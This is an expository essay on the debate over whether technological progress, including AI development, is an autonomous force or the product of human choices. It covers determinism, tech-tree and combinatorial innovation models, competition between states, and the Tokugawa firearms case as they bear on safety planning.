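# Is Technological Progress an External Force or the Sum of Human Effort? The Dispute and Its Consequences for Safety Planning

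## What it means to call technological progress an external force

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people know how to make and do. Historians, economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued since at least the nineteenth century over what drives it. Some treat technology as a force with a logic of its own, to which societies adjust as they adjust to climate. Others treat it as the sum of what people choose to work on, so different choices would have led to a different pace of progress or different machines. The first view is usually called technological determinism, a family of claims that technology follows its own course, that it shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. Critics use the label far more often than supporters do, generally to dismiss a view, and this has made its meaning less clear.

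The same argument is now made about artificial intelligence. When a friend asked the economist Tyler Cowen what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered "Not much." In *Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution*, Cowen writes that economic and political circumstances will affect the exact speed, but he expects "the logic of artificial intelligence" to influence it most. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, urged his industry in a post to rethink the assumption that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every field) is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yet he also wrote in the same post that "Superintelligence is arriving." Whether he contradicted himself depends on which of at least three meanings we give to the idea that a development lies outside human control.

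### Outside the model, outside one person's control, outside everyone's control

In economics, a quantity is external, or exogenous, when a model takes it as given, and endogenous when the model explains it. For example, a model of one bakery takes the price of flour as given, while a model of the whole flour market explains that price. Some well-known models of economic growth take technology as given in the same way. This shows only that the modeller chose not to explain technology within the model, not that technology is beyond human influence, although readers of such models sometimes infer that it is.

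"External" can also mean beyond the control of any one person or firm. In a much stronger sense, it can mean beyond the control of everyone acting together through laws, treaties or shared customs. A competitive market price is external only in the first sense, because no single buyer or seller controls it but people can change it together through laws.

Suppose that 10,000 bakeries each buy 10 − *p* sacks of flour a day when the price is *p* dollars a sack, and that the mills together offer 10,000 × *p* sacks a day. The price settles at 5 dollars, where supply equals demand. If one bakery closes, the price falls by about a fortieth of a cent, so an owner who closed hers to make flour cheaper would have no noticeable effect. But if all 10,000 bakeries halved their orders at every price, flour would fall to about 3.33 dollars.

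In a market with many bakers, the price of bread results entirely from people's decisions, yet each baker has to take it as given. Technological progress could work in the same way. Every invention could be human work, and the general advance could still continue whatever any one inventor, company or government did. Pointing out that people make technology, or that no single person can stop it, therefore settles very little, because both can be true and most parties to the dispute could accept both. They disagree about whether everyone acting together could change the course of progress.

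How much control a single actor has over technological progress depends on its size relative to its field. A small bakery can't move the price of flour, but a chain that bought a third of all the flour would. Similarly, one team among thousands of interchangeable ones has little influence on a research field's progress, while one of only three capable laboratories can have much more.

The agreement would also be hard to keep. At a price of 3.33 dollars, each baker would like to buy 6.67 sacks, twice what she promised to buy, and she can reason that her own extra sacks will hardly affect the price. The bakers can lower the price together, but they may have no way to hold each other to the agreement. "Beyond everyone's control" can therefore mean that no joint action would make a difference, as with the laws of physics. It can also mean that joint action would make a difference but people will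 never manage it, which is the sense in which an arms race might be beyond control.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the strongest recent statement of the view that humanity cannot control technological progress even by acting together. Barnett and colleagues, who work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, reject the picture of humanity as a ship's captain who picks a destination. They compare it instead to a stream running down into a valley, where people can put up barriers but the water still reaches the valley floor. They attribute this to "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives," but the two work differently. The claim about physical constraints is sound as far as it goes, since nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses, and no parliament could have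 voted otherwise. The claim about incentives is that a nation that refuses advanced AI will fall far behind the rest. This may well be so, but it describes the position of one nation while the others go ahead. To extend the argument to humanity as a whole, Barnett and colleagues need the further claim that nations will not restrain themselves together, which they support with historical cases where governments tried to hold back a very useful technology and failed.

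Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI alignment, attacked this step in a reply on the forum LessWrong. He grants that humanity is not now "a very coordinated agent", but objects that Barnett and colleagues leave no room for this to change. He sees a trend towards civilisation acting more deliberately, and argues that a civilisation that did so could steer its way through the tech tree, the order in which inventions depend on one another. The trend is his own reading and is open to dispute, but if the future is fixed only because people will fail to coordinate, then calling it "fixed" is a forecast about politics. That forecast may be a good one, but it is less certain than a claim about lenses, and it could hold for one technology and fail for another, depending on how many actors there are and how easily they can watch each other.

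Wang's two remarks are consistent on this reading. He expects superintelligence to arrive on what he calls the "default path", and he thinks leaving that path probably requires the whole industry to act differently.

Progress can also escape control because nobody tries to control it. *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, attributes a version of this idea to the French social theorist Jacques Ellul, who held that technology need not be autonomous but becomes so because people have given up responsibility for it. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whose book *Autonomous Technology* has a passage on "technological drift", made a related point. According to the notes, he argued that people may control individual developments while innovation as a whole goes uncontrolled, because much of modern change consists of unintended consequences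 to which people adapt afterward. A society in this condition would accurately describe its experience by calling technology an outside force, but would underestimate its ability to control it. The size of that error depends on whether the neglect is a habit people could drop or a result of how large and interlocked technical systems have become. Winner also gives weight to the second possibility.

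### Two claims under one name

The discussion so far has concerned what drives technology, but "technological determinism" is also the name for the claim that technology shapes society. Karl Marx famously expressed this claim when he wrote that the hand-mill brings a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits that remark with launching the modern debate.

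The two claims are logically separate. Someone could believe that inventions arrive on a course of their own and that each society decides what to do with them. Many people hold the reverse combination. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* cites US senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 video lecture, "AI could wipe out the working class", as an example of this kind of thinking, though Sanders doesn't name it. Someone who warns that AI could transform working life attributes great power over society to technology, but need not believe that AI has to come. People often issue such warnings because they want a government to step in. Barnett and colleagues accept both claims. They hold that certain technologies and certain social structures must emerge at given stages of development.

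The question is mainly whether technology follows its own course. Its effects on society matter when they influence that course, for example when a weapon affects which states survive to develop later weapons.

Smith reports that historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally find them to be social products, open to democratic control. The flour market is a reason to treat these as two separate claims, because a price is also a social product, and that doesn't establish that the public can control it. Historical research can show that a technology is a social product by showing that engineers, investors and officials made it, and what they wanted from it. Whether voters or governments could have redirected it is a question about collective power. To answer that, historians need separate evidence, such as cases in which a public did redirect a technology and the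 change lasted.

### What might be fixed about an invention

Arguments about inevitability also go wrong because people disagree about what it is that may be inevitable. On 14 February 1876, for example, a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent application for the telephone. On the same day, a lawyer for Elisha Gray filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in preparation, for an almost identical design. Bell got the patent. The episode raises at least five separate questions, and Barnett and colleagues answer them differently for technology in general.

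| What might be fixed | The question for the telephone | The answer of Barnett and colleagues for technology in general |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Would anyone ever have built one? | Fixed, at least where the advantage is quick and very large |
| Date | Would it have come in 1876, or much earlier or later? | Open: people can delay a technology or hasten it |
| Order | Could it have come before people knew how to produce an electric current? | Roughly fixed |
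| Form | Would it have worked in roughly the way Bell's did? | Roughly fixed |
| Owner | Would Bell have held the patent, or Gray? | Open |

Their position is less sweeping than their title. They allow that regulation can delay a technology, and "only delay" can mean anything from a few months to several generations. They describe the one real choice as whether to hasten full automation themselves or leave it to others. They end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would make no sense if the date were fixed too. The date also matters to them. They want automation sooner partly because it could bring medical cures that extend the lives of billions of people now living, and for those people a delay of forty years would be almost as bad as never getting the cures.

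If people can change when technologies arrive, they can also change some of the order in which they arrive. Lens-grinding has to precede the telescope because the telescope depends on it, but many pairs of inventions have no such link. A vaccine and a weapon, for example, may sit on separate branches of the tech tree, so either could come first. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, builds on this possibility in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize. He argues that people should reject total determinism because differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, is achievable. For his argument, it is enough that a protective invention can arrive some years before the danger it guards against, even if people cannot abolish the dangerous technology.

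### Four positions, and why a planner has to choose among them

Four positions recur in the literature. The first is that nature sets the order of inventions, since each depends on others, and that inventions tend to appear soon after their prerequisites. The second is that people could in principle refuse a technology, but those who do lose out to military and economic competitors, which leaves hardly any choice. The third, held by many economists, is that progress is the sum of human work, so its pace depends on how much work goes into finding new ideas. The fourth, held by many historians and sociologists, is that technology could have taken other paths, because small early differences can decide which of several workable designs is widely adopted. These positions conflict only partly. A person could accept both the first, which is mainly about the order of inventions, and the third, which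 is mainly about their dates, while doubting that competition decides everything.

The distinction matters to anyone who plans for dangerous technologies, whether in a ministry, a company or a charity. Take a planner who expects that within ten years a small group will be able to engineer a pandemic virus. If she regards the date as given, she prepares for it by stockpiling masks, paying for vaccine research and drilling the hospitals. If she believes that research effort sets the date, she can also try to delay it by steering money away from the riskiest experiments or seeking an agreement among the countries that fund them. Some economists already treat the pace of technology as a choice. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines what rate of technological growth would minimise the danger of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects, a question with practical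 use only if somebody can influence the rate. How much the planner can influence it depends on whom she works for, since a charity with ten staff has to take the rate as given and a coalition of large governments does not. If she wrongly takes the date as given, she misses a chance to delay it, and if she wrongly believes that she can move it, she may spend time and money on a failed campaign that the hospitals needed.

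## The view that inventions arrive in a fixed order

Almost everyone agrees that some inventions depend on earlier ones. People who believe that inventions arrive in a fixed order go further and claim that an invention follows fairly soon once its prerequisites exist, whoever is working at the time. If that were true, technology would have developed in much the same way whatever people had wanted from it.

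Ellul described technique as something that augments itself. It could do so without a will, because each new method becomes material for further methods, and many small improvements can add up to growth that nobody planned. Winner's idea of technological drift is similar, and both ideas help explain why technology might keep growing with nobody in charge. They don't explain why it should grow in one particular order, since unplanned growth could happen in many different orders.

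The economist Heilbroner (1967) gave checkable evidence for this view in *Do Machines Make History?*. Several people often make the same invention at about the same time, inventions rarely leap far ahead of the knowledge of their day, and people can to some extent predict what technology will bring. The absence of leaps shows only that inventions don't come too early, since a society could leave a possible invention unmade for a thousand years without skipping a step. Simultaneous invention is stronger evidence against long delays because it suggests that several people were already working at the edge of what was possible, but it isn't evidence about inventions that nobody was working on.

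Forecasters would give the fixed-order view its best support if they could name inventions and their order in advance. The builder of a large historical tech tree, writing in Asterisk, doubts that the tree makes this possible. Knowing how past technologies led to one another doesn't reveal the next big one, just as knowing political history doesn't necessarily help anyone predict current events.

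The technology writer Kevin Kelly built a fuller case on simultaneous invention in *What Technology Wants*. He argues that if history were rerun, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. Once the supporting technologies are in place, the next step seems to follow promptly, and if one inventor doesn't take it, another will. He limits this claim to the general type of an invention. He thinks the incandescent electric light was inevitable in roughly the era when it appeared, but a coil of tungsten in an oval vacuum bulb was not. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their bulbs differed in filament shape, wire material and base design.

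Kelly's distinction makes the view more believable, but also less informative. The more loosely we describe an invention, the more likely it is that something will fit the description. It was close to certain that people would find some way of getting light from electricity, but not that they would make Edison's bulb. A safety planner often cares about features that Kelly leaves open, such as whether a machine fails safely.

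One of Kelly's own examples shows how much can depend on them. During the Second World War, six isolated teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each found the formula for calculating the critical mass needed for a nuclear chain reaction. Four treated it as mere theory. Two used it in their experiments, and one of these built a bomb. As Kelly says, the formula looks inevitable at that date. The teams used it very differently, although one team was enough to produce the bomb.

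### The argument from the tech tree

Barnett and colleagues put the view in its most ambitious form. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Each innovation rests on earlier discoveries, which limits what people can develop and when. This is empirical, and easy to confirm in particular cases.
2. People discover this order of dependence and do not design it. This is mainly conceptual, and it follows if the dependence comes from physics and not from custom.
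3. Technologies routinely appear soon after they become possible, often from several inventors at once. This is an empirical claim about how long inventions wait.
4. Isolated societies arrive at the same basic technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. The convergence is empirical, and the rest is an inference from it.
5. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent it fail. This is an empirical claim about politics.
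6. Humanity will therefore develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever it chooses now. This is the conclusion.

The argument for a fixed order depends mostly on the claim that technologies appear soon after they become possible, because the fact that some technologies require others does not by itself determine the order. The historical tech tree in Asterisk is a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links that never loop back, and such a graph usually allows many orders. Suppose that B needs A, that D needs C, and that nothing else connects them. The four inventions can then arrive in six different orders. With ten separate pairs, the number of possible orders exceeds two quadrillion. The tree has more than 1,550 technologies and a little over 1,700 connections, which would allow an enormous number of orders, although its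 builder warns that many connections are still missing.

If every invention came soon after its prerequisites, most of this freedom would disappear. The dates of an invention's prerequisites would determine when it arrived, and the same would be true of each prerequisite, back to the first stone tools.

Barnett and colleagues give a recent example of an invention that soon followed its prerequisite. They infer from the revenues of the chipmaker NVIDIA that the computing power needed for a language model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But those revenues depended on how much NVIDIA's customers chose to spend on chips. If they had spent half as much, the computing power would presumably have come later, and GPT-4 could still have followed two years after that. An invention can therefore arrive soon after its prerequisite even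 when people have a lot of influence over the dates of both.

The example also starts from a famous invention and looks back for the last prerequisite to appear. To find out how long inventions usually take once they become possible, a historian would have to start from the prerequisites and include the inventions that took centuries or never came.

Kelly compares technology with biological evolution, as do Barnett and colleagues. Vertebrates and cephalopods (such as squid and octopuses) independently evolved camera-like eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. This is a good reason to think that some problems have few efficient solutions, but a weaker reason to think that people will find those solutions on schedule. Animals reproduce and vary without funding, whereas research continues only if people fund it and do the work.

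### A model of goods that combine

The theory of the adjacent possible, or TAP, is a mathematical version of the idea that technology builds on itself. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who proposed it, uses "the adjacent possible" to mean everything that could arise next from what exists now. ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025) illustrates the idea with the first passenger trains. They combined steam locomotives already used in coal mines with carriages previously pulled by horses, so they entered the adjacent possible only after someone had built a steam engine.

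Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Technology*, applied the theory to economic history. Their equation, which Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, reproduce, is:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + P × Σ αᵢ × C(Mₜ₋₁, i), with the sum running from i = 1 to i = Mₜ₋₁

- Mₜ is the number of distinct types of goods in period t, and Mₜ₋₁ is the number one period earlier.
- i is the number of goods that go into a combination. When i is 1, somebody modifies a single good.
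- C(Mₜ₋₁, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods from those that already exist.
- αᵢ is the share of combinations of size i that are plausible enough for somebody to try.
- P is the probability that a plausible combination yields a new good of value.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every size of combination.

The equation is easiest to follow if goods combine only in pairs. Ten goods make 45 pairs, and 100 goods make 4,950. If 1% of pairs yield a new good in each round, ten goods produce 0.45 new ones a round, while 100 produce 49.5. A stock ten times as large therefore produces 110 times as many new goods. Starting from ten goods, the total takes twelve rounds to pass 20, another ten to pass 100, and three more to pass 1,500.

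Koppl and his co-authors use this curve to explain the Industrial Revolution. For thousands of years people had few goods to combine, so new ones came slowly, and then the number of combinations exploded. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), by Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, had already explained the takeoff with an earlier version of the model, without special causes such as English institutions, Christianity or a new respect for commerce. On their account, the same tinkering had been going on for at least 200,000 years and was certain to take off eventually.

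A related paper shows what "certain" means here. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version in which new goods arrive at random. If no good ever disappears, they proved, the number of goods becomes infinite within a finite time with probability one. They also calculated the average wait. In their simplest case, αᵢ shrinks by a constant factor α with each extra good in the combination, and the average wait from a starting stock of M₀ goods is:

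(1/P) × Σ 1/((1 + α)ⁿ − 1), with the sum running over n = M₀, M₀ + 1, M₀ + 2 and so on

With ten goods at the start, α at 0.01 and P at 1, the average wait before the explosion is about 242 units of time, with a standard deviation of about 12. The number of goods cannot become infinite, so the model must stop applying at some point, as acknowledged in the 2023 book. The explosion is inevitable in this model for any P above zero, but its date depends heavily on how often people's attempts succeed. Halving P doubles the average wait.

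The guarantee is weaker when goods can be lost. *The TAP equation* (2022) includes a term for goods that expire, which removes a fixed fraction of the stock at each step. Steel and his co-authors proved that, with losses, the random version of their process must end in either explosion or extinction. ProSocial World takes this as a reason to doubt that restricting innovation would work, since the process never settles into a balance. But the proof assumes that the probabilities of trying and succeeding depend only on the number of goods, and a society that restricted innovation would change those probabilities.

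The model also gives less support to a fixed order than the talk of inevitability around it suggests. Its equation counts goods without identifying them, so two histories could have the same number of goods at every date but completely different goods. Felin and Singell point out that αᵢ depends only on the number of goods in a combination, not on which goods they are. The book notes that the Wright brothers did not try combining locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds, but its equation treats that combination the same as any other set of three.

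Somebody has to choose what to try, because there are too many possible combinations to test them all. Felin and Singell calculate that 50 elements allow more than a quadrillion combinations, which would take over two billion years to test at one a minute. They propose that people narrow the search with theories about what might work. If so, people's theories affect which inventions come first. Koppl and his co-authors partly allow for this, since they hold that nobody can list the possible combinations in advance and that good ones may go untried. Their model is therefore hard to reconcile with Heilbroner's claim that technology is predictable.

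### Diamond's objection and the possible replies

The sharpest criticism of the model concerns the role it gives human choice. *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (Diamond, 2026) distinguishes a core version, in which human choice plays no part, from an augmented version, in which it plays a limited part. As evidence of the core version, Diamond quotes a passage from the 2023 book in which automobiles emerge from the division of labour "like stones heaved out of the New England soil by an autumnal frost."

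Diamond's main complaint is that the model holds P and the αᵢ constant. He argues that both should vary with the rule of law, the supply of funding, the perseverance of inventors and whether a society honours its inventors or imprisons them. He writes that the modellers exclude human agency "not by observation or argument, but by assumption" when they fix these values.

He also thinks the modellers chose their values to suit the result. They set P at 0.0006, meaning that six in 10,000 plausible combinations succeed, and Diamond finds no independent evidence for this figure. ProSocial World confirms that the model matched 2,000 years of world economic output after its makers had adjusted the parameters. This fit shows that the model can produce the historical curve, but other models might too. The comparison with patents is a somewhat more independent check. A few American patents from 1835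 to 2010 have very many "descendants" (later patents that cite them directly or through others), and the slope of the distribution of descendants is 1.30. Simulations of the model gave slopes from 1.10 to 1.35, depending on the parameters. This range includes the observed slope, but it is wide enough that a match was fairly likely.

Another of Diamond's objections seems weaker. In practice the modellers allow at most four goods in a combination, and he replies that even a pencil has five components: wood, paint, graphite, a brass ferrule and an eraser. But people can make a pencil in stages, first joining the graphite to the wood and then adding the other parts. In the process Steel and colleagues describe, each new item can become a component of later ones, so the limit applies to a single step and not to the finished good.

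Koppl and colleagues have an answer on human agency in their 2018 paper, which discusses "grabbing," the seizure of goods that others have made. They retell a Roman story in which an artisan shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed to protect the value of gold. Grabbing lowers P, they write, but even a very low P eventually leads to takeoff. They could say the same of bad laws, poor schools or timid investors. On this view, people influence how soon takeoff happens, but it still happens.

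Diamond anticipates this reply and says they can't make it, because they need fixed parameters to get a long stagnation followed by an explosion. That is too strong. In the random version without losses, P multiplies the rate at which every kind of new good appears, so changing P only changes how fast the process runs. The same explosion still comes, earlier or later, unless P falls to zero or shrinks towards zero fast enough. Diamond is right that sufficiently bad institutions could have that effect. He is also right that the reply concedes a lot. If P were half as large throughout, a process due to take off after 2,000 years would need 4,000 on average. Most historians of the Industrial Revolution want to know why it happened when and where it did, and a planner wants to know how many years are left. If P depends on what people do, calling the explosion inevitable answers neither question.

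### From "B requires A" to "B will follow A"

All these arguments rely on the inference that if B requires A, then B will follow A. But "B requires A" means only that nobody can make B without A, not that somebody will make B once A exists. A cake requires flour, but a bag of flour may never become a cake. Steel and his co-authors, who are otherwise friendly to the idea of an inevitable explosion, write that what exists now enables what could arise next but does not necessarily cause it.

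The hourglass is a good test of whether inventions appear soon after they become possible. It needs blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, and it works on a principle similar to that of the water clock, which Egyptians had at least 3,500 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass, according to Asterisk, is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after Europeans had begun to build fully mechanical clocks. By then the main ingredients had been available for more than a thousand years. Older hourglasses may have existed and been lost, but the current evidence counts against the idea that inventions appear promptly.

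A defender could reply that some other prerequisite was missing, perhaps a finer sand or a trade that needed a cheap timer. That may be true of the hourglass. But if defenders can add demand, money and interest to the list of prerequisites whenever an invention comes late, then "all the prerequisites are in place" means little more than "somebody has made it." To keep the claim testable, they have to name the prerequisites before they look at the date. Demand and money also depend on human choices, so including them makes those choices prerequisites too.

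The step is more reasonable if "will follow" means only "will follow eventually." Suppose that A exists and that each year there is a fixed chance that somebody makes B. If the chance is 5%, the average wait is 20 years, and the probability that B is still missing after 50 years is about 8%. If the chance is 0.1%, the average wait is 1,000 years, and the probability that B is still missing after 50 years is about 95%. In both cases, somebody will make B if people keep trying for long enough. The yearly chance depends on how many people are looking, how well they search and how hard the problem is, and it drops to zero if everybody gives up.

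The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify when or in what order this will happen. Because it concerns capabilities rather than particular inventions, it would come true even if people reached the same capability with a very different machine. It also does not predict that the efforts will continue, so a civilisation that collapsed or gave up research for good would not refute it.

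The conjecture is still a bold claim, because its condition is only that development efforts in general continue. Suppose that every government banned research on one dangerous technology while work in all other fields went on. The condition would still be met, so the conjecture implies that somebody would eventually gain the forbidden capability anyway. A defender might argue that progress in neighbouring fields would keep making the forbidden step easier, until a small group could take it in secret. That is plausible for a technology that needs only common equipment and published knowledge, but less so for one that needs a rare material or a very large factory, which inspectors could watch for as long as governments were willing to pay them.

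## The view that competition leaves societies little choice

A government that bans a dangerous line of research has to worry that its neighbours may continue it. Some writers think this worry explains much of the history of technology. On their view, people do all the work and make all the choices, but rivals punish those who choose differently. A king who refuses to buy cannon loses his castles to a rival who has cannon, and a mill owner who refuses a faster loom loses her customers. After enough of these losses, most of the remaining kings and mill owners have cannon and fast looms, including those who would have preferred a world without them.

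This view does not require inventions to arrive in a fixed order. It is also compatible with the belief that technology is entirely human work, since the pressure comes from other people. Barnett and colleagues rely on it for the political step in their argument.

### Dafoe's account

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this view in a 2015 paper. He wanted to defend "technological determinism" against its critics, and he began with the meaning of "technology." In Smith's 1994 collection, Bruce Bimber had argued that a determinism can be truly technological only if "technology" means artefacts alone. Brian Martin, who reviewed the collection, explains that a broader definition, which includes production processes, also brings in society. If "the factory" includes the shifts, the foremen and the wages, then the claim that the factory changed society partly means that society changed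 itself.

Bimber found that "technological determinism" was used for three different ideas: that norms such as efficiency have become detached from political and ethical values, that technology causes social practice, and that nobody can foresee technology's effects. Only the causal idea passes his test, and Martin remarks that hardly any historian of technology holds it. Dafoe's typology is less strict because it treats determinism as a matter of degree. The competition view is fairly determinist about both technology's course and its effects, since it holds that nobody steers the overall result and that this result deeply affects how people live.

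Dafoe called his mechanism military–economic adaptationism. It concerns sociotechnical systems, meaning machines together with the organisations, skills and rules that people need to use them. Suppose states at first differ in what they build and how they run it, and then one of them builds a railway. It can now move an army to the border in days and sell its grain in distant cities. Its neighbours can copy the railway, match the advantage in some other way, or accept that they will lose trade and perhaps territory. Those that copy it also need engineering schools, a treasury that can borrow and officers who can keep to a timetable. After some decades, the surviving states have similar schools and treasuries as well as similar track, although no government intended this.

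*Technological inevitability* (2008), a blog post on this kind of reasoning, describes the underlying logic: a technology opens up new possibilities, and people or organisations recognise them and try to exploit them. Each step requires somebody to act, so the mechanism can fail if they don't notice the opportunity, can't afford to pursue it or are barred by law from doing so. Competition puts those who fail to act at a disadvantage, but such failures can still happen.

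The historian William McNeill gave a similar account of the last five centuries. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016) of his book *The Pursuit of Power*, market competition and military force acted on each other and together greatly sped up technological and economic development from about 1500. He also held that technological changes that make weapons scarcer or cheaper alter how concentrated power is and how steep the social hierarchy is.

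Dafoe argued that determinists and their constructivist critics (who explain technologies by the aims and conflicts of the groups involved) can each be right under certain conditions, above all at different scales. Someone who studies one railway over ten years will find disputes over its route and ownership that could have gone either way, while someone who compares all the large powers over a century will mostly notice that they built railways.

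Competition can leave politicians almost free to refuse a technology now and still narrow the options of later generations, because small differences in economic growth compound. If a technology adds one percentage point a year to growth, a state that refuses it will face a rival with an economy about 10% larger after ten years, assuming they started level and otherwise grew alike. Many governments could accept that gap. After a hundred years, the rival's economy will be 2.7 times as large.

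Military–economic adaptationism is a special case of a broader theory that Dafoe called sociotechnical selectionism, in which the process that determines which systems spread need not be war or trade. A design might instead spread because an influential profession likes it, which would be a constructivist result. Military–economic adaptationism applies where military and economic competition outweighs such preferences, and how often that happens is a historical question.

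The evidence for this view is easy to overstate. If we call a system "fit" merely because it spread, then the claim that fit systems spread can't be wrong, so a historian needs to measure its advantage in some other way, for example by output per worker or the range of a gun. Leaders' beliefs about technology also complicate the evidence. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing, and adds that soldiers and political leaders often seem to see technology as transformative. If a ministry buys a weapon because it expects the weapon to change everything, the record of the purchase doesn't show whether the threat was real or exaggerated.

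### The economic force field

Heilbroner based a related position on markets. As Martin summarises it, his 1967 essay confined the claim to capitalism, where the market pushes technology in a single direction. He already attached many qualifications, including that societies push technology in different directions. Later, in Smith's collection, he weakened his claim further, to a "soft determinism" in which technology and society affect each other.

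Heilbroner kept the contrast between capitalist and earlier societies, however. *No True Scotland*, an essay on which past societies count as evidence about technology, quotes him as saying that technical change before capitalism seems more contingent to him than it does "when an economic force field guides its applications and consequences." He thought historians could say far more about the path of technology in the nineteenth-century United States than about its path in ancient China or the Roman empire.

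The metaphor comes from physics, where a magnetic field lines up iron filings that nobody has arranged. In a market, prices have a similar effect on mill owners. If a new machine lets one mill make cloth for eight pence a yard while the rest need ten, its owner can charge nine. The others then lose money on every yard until they buy the same machine, find another saving or close, even if they prefer their old looms. Families that weave their own cloth don't face this pressure, so in a society where most do, a better loom may spread slowly or not at all.

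Peter Perdue, a historian who also contributed to the collection, replied that agrarian societies were hardly static. He argued that historians should apply the same kinds of argument to farming and industrial societies, because they would then be less inclined to assume that real technological change began with the Industrial Revolution and then followed a logic of its own. He pointed to research on continuities between the two kinds of society, including "proto-industrialization," the growth of manufacturing before the factory. His own cases, which Martin describes, came from farming in China, medieval western Europe and eighteenth-century Russia. No single driving force, whether technology, population or class structure, could explain these cases. He proposed an "equilibrium" model in which several factors reinforce one another.

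Perdue's reply weakens the sharp distinction between the two kinds of society more than it weakens the force field idea. Mills did go out of business when rivals undercut them. But if several factors held a farming system in place, competition was at most one of them, and the same could be true of an industrial economy. *No True Scotland* also gives a practical reason to study older cases, which is that where change was slow, historians can follow the effects of one innovation before the next arrives.

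Martin also complains that the collection gives the market too much prominence and contains little about how states direct technology. This matters because governments help create the force field by enforcing contracts and deciding what firms may sell. A law can change which choices put a firm at a disadvantage without ending competition. If a country forbids all its paintmakers to use lead, for example, none of them loses customers to a domestic rival that still uses it.

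### A game between two states

States have no government above them to pass such a law. In a simple game that illustrates the consequences, two states choose at the same time whether to adopt a dangerous technology or show restraint. Each cares only about its own payoff, and higher numbers are better.

| | State B restrains | State B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
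| State A adopts | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, State A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by restraining. If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by restraining. Adopting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both adopt and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the bakers who wanted cheaper flour faced a version of it.

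Suppose inspectors now check both states, and any state that adopts has 2 deducted from its payoff. If B restrains, A gets 2 by adopting and 3 by restraining. If B adopts, A gets −1 by adopting and 0 by restraining. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states restrain, each gets 3, and neither is penalized.

The technology and the states' ambitions are the same in both versions. The pressure that led the states to adopt the technology depended on the lack of enforcement. People can change that by bringing in inspectors, though a later government could expel them.

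With these payoffs, any certain penalty above 1 is enough to deter adoption. A penalty of 2 still works if inspectors miss some adopters, provided they catch more than half. But if the payoff from adopting alone were 10 instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 7. Barnett and colleagues therefore have reason to single out technologies with overwhelming advantages, because a treaty with modest enforcement would fail to prevent their adoption.

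How well the game describes a real technology depends on whether both sides are worse off when both adopt it than when neither does. With many technologies, they are better off. If two states both adopt a new vaccine, each gains from the other's healthier travellers, so there is no dilemma, and competition speeds both towards something they wanted anyway. Planners have difficulty with technologies such as a new kind of weapon, which each side wants to have but would prefer that nobody had.

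### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan offers a long test of this view. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in the 1540s, during a civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Warlords who used guns well gained an advantage over those who did not, much as we would expect from Dafoe's mechanism. Then the Tokugawa family won the war. From 1603 its shoguns ruled over more than 200 regional lords, and after a last major rebellion in the 1630s the country was largely at peace for two centuries. The shogunate controlled gunmaking and restricted foreign trade. Japanese gunners still relied mostly on matchlocks while European armies adopted better weapons.

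Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* made this famous as the story of a people who went back from guns to swords. Historians of Japan dispute much of it. Guns never disappeared. Lords kept them in their arsenals, and farmers used them to drive boar and deer from the fields. Peace explains the decline in their military use more simply than warriors' distaste for them does, since soldiers with nobody to fight had little reason to improve their weapons. The shoguns also wanted to keep possible rebels weak. The decline looks more like peacetime neglect, with some deliberate control, than a nation's decision to renounce a technology.

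Read this way, the case supports both the competition view and the lesson of the game. The regional lords were rivals who had recently fought one another with guns. They stopped because the shogun, who was stronger than any of them, could watch them and punish whoever armed too heavily. He was the enforcer that the two states in the game at first lacked. But he could not restrain foreign powers. News of China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese officials, and in 1853 an American squadron arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate and several of the lords hurried to buy modern guns and ships. In 1868 opponents of the shogunate overthrew it, and the new Meiji government built a conscript army modeled on Western armies.

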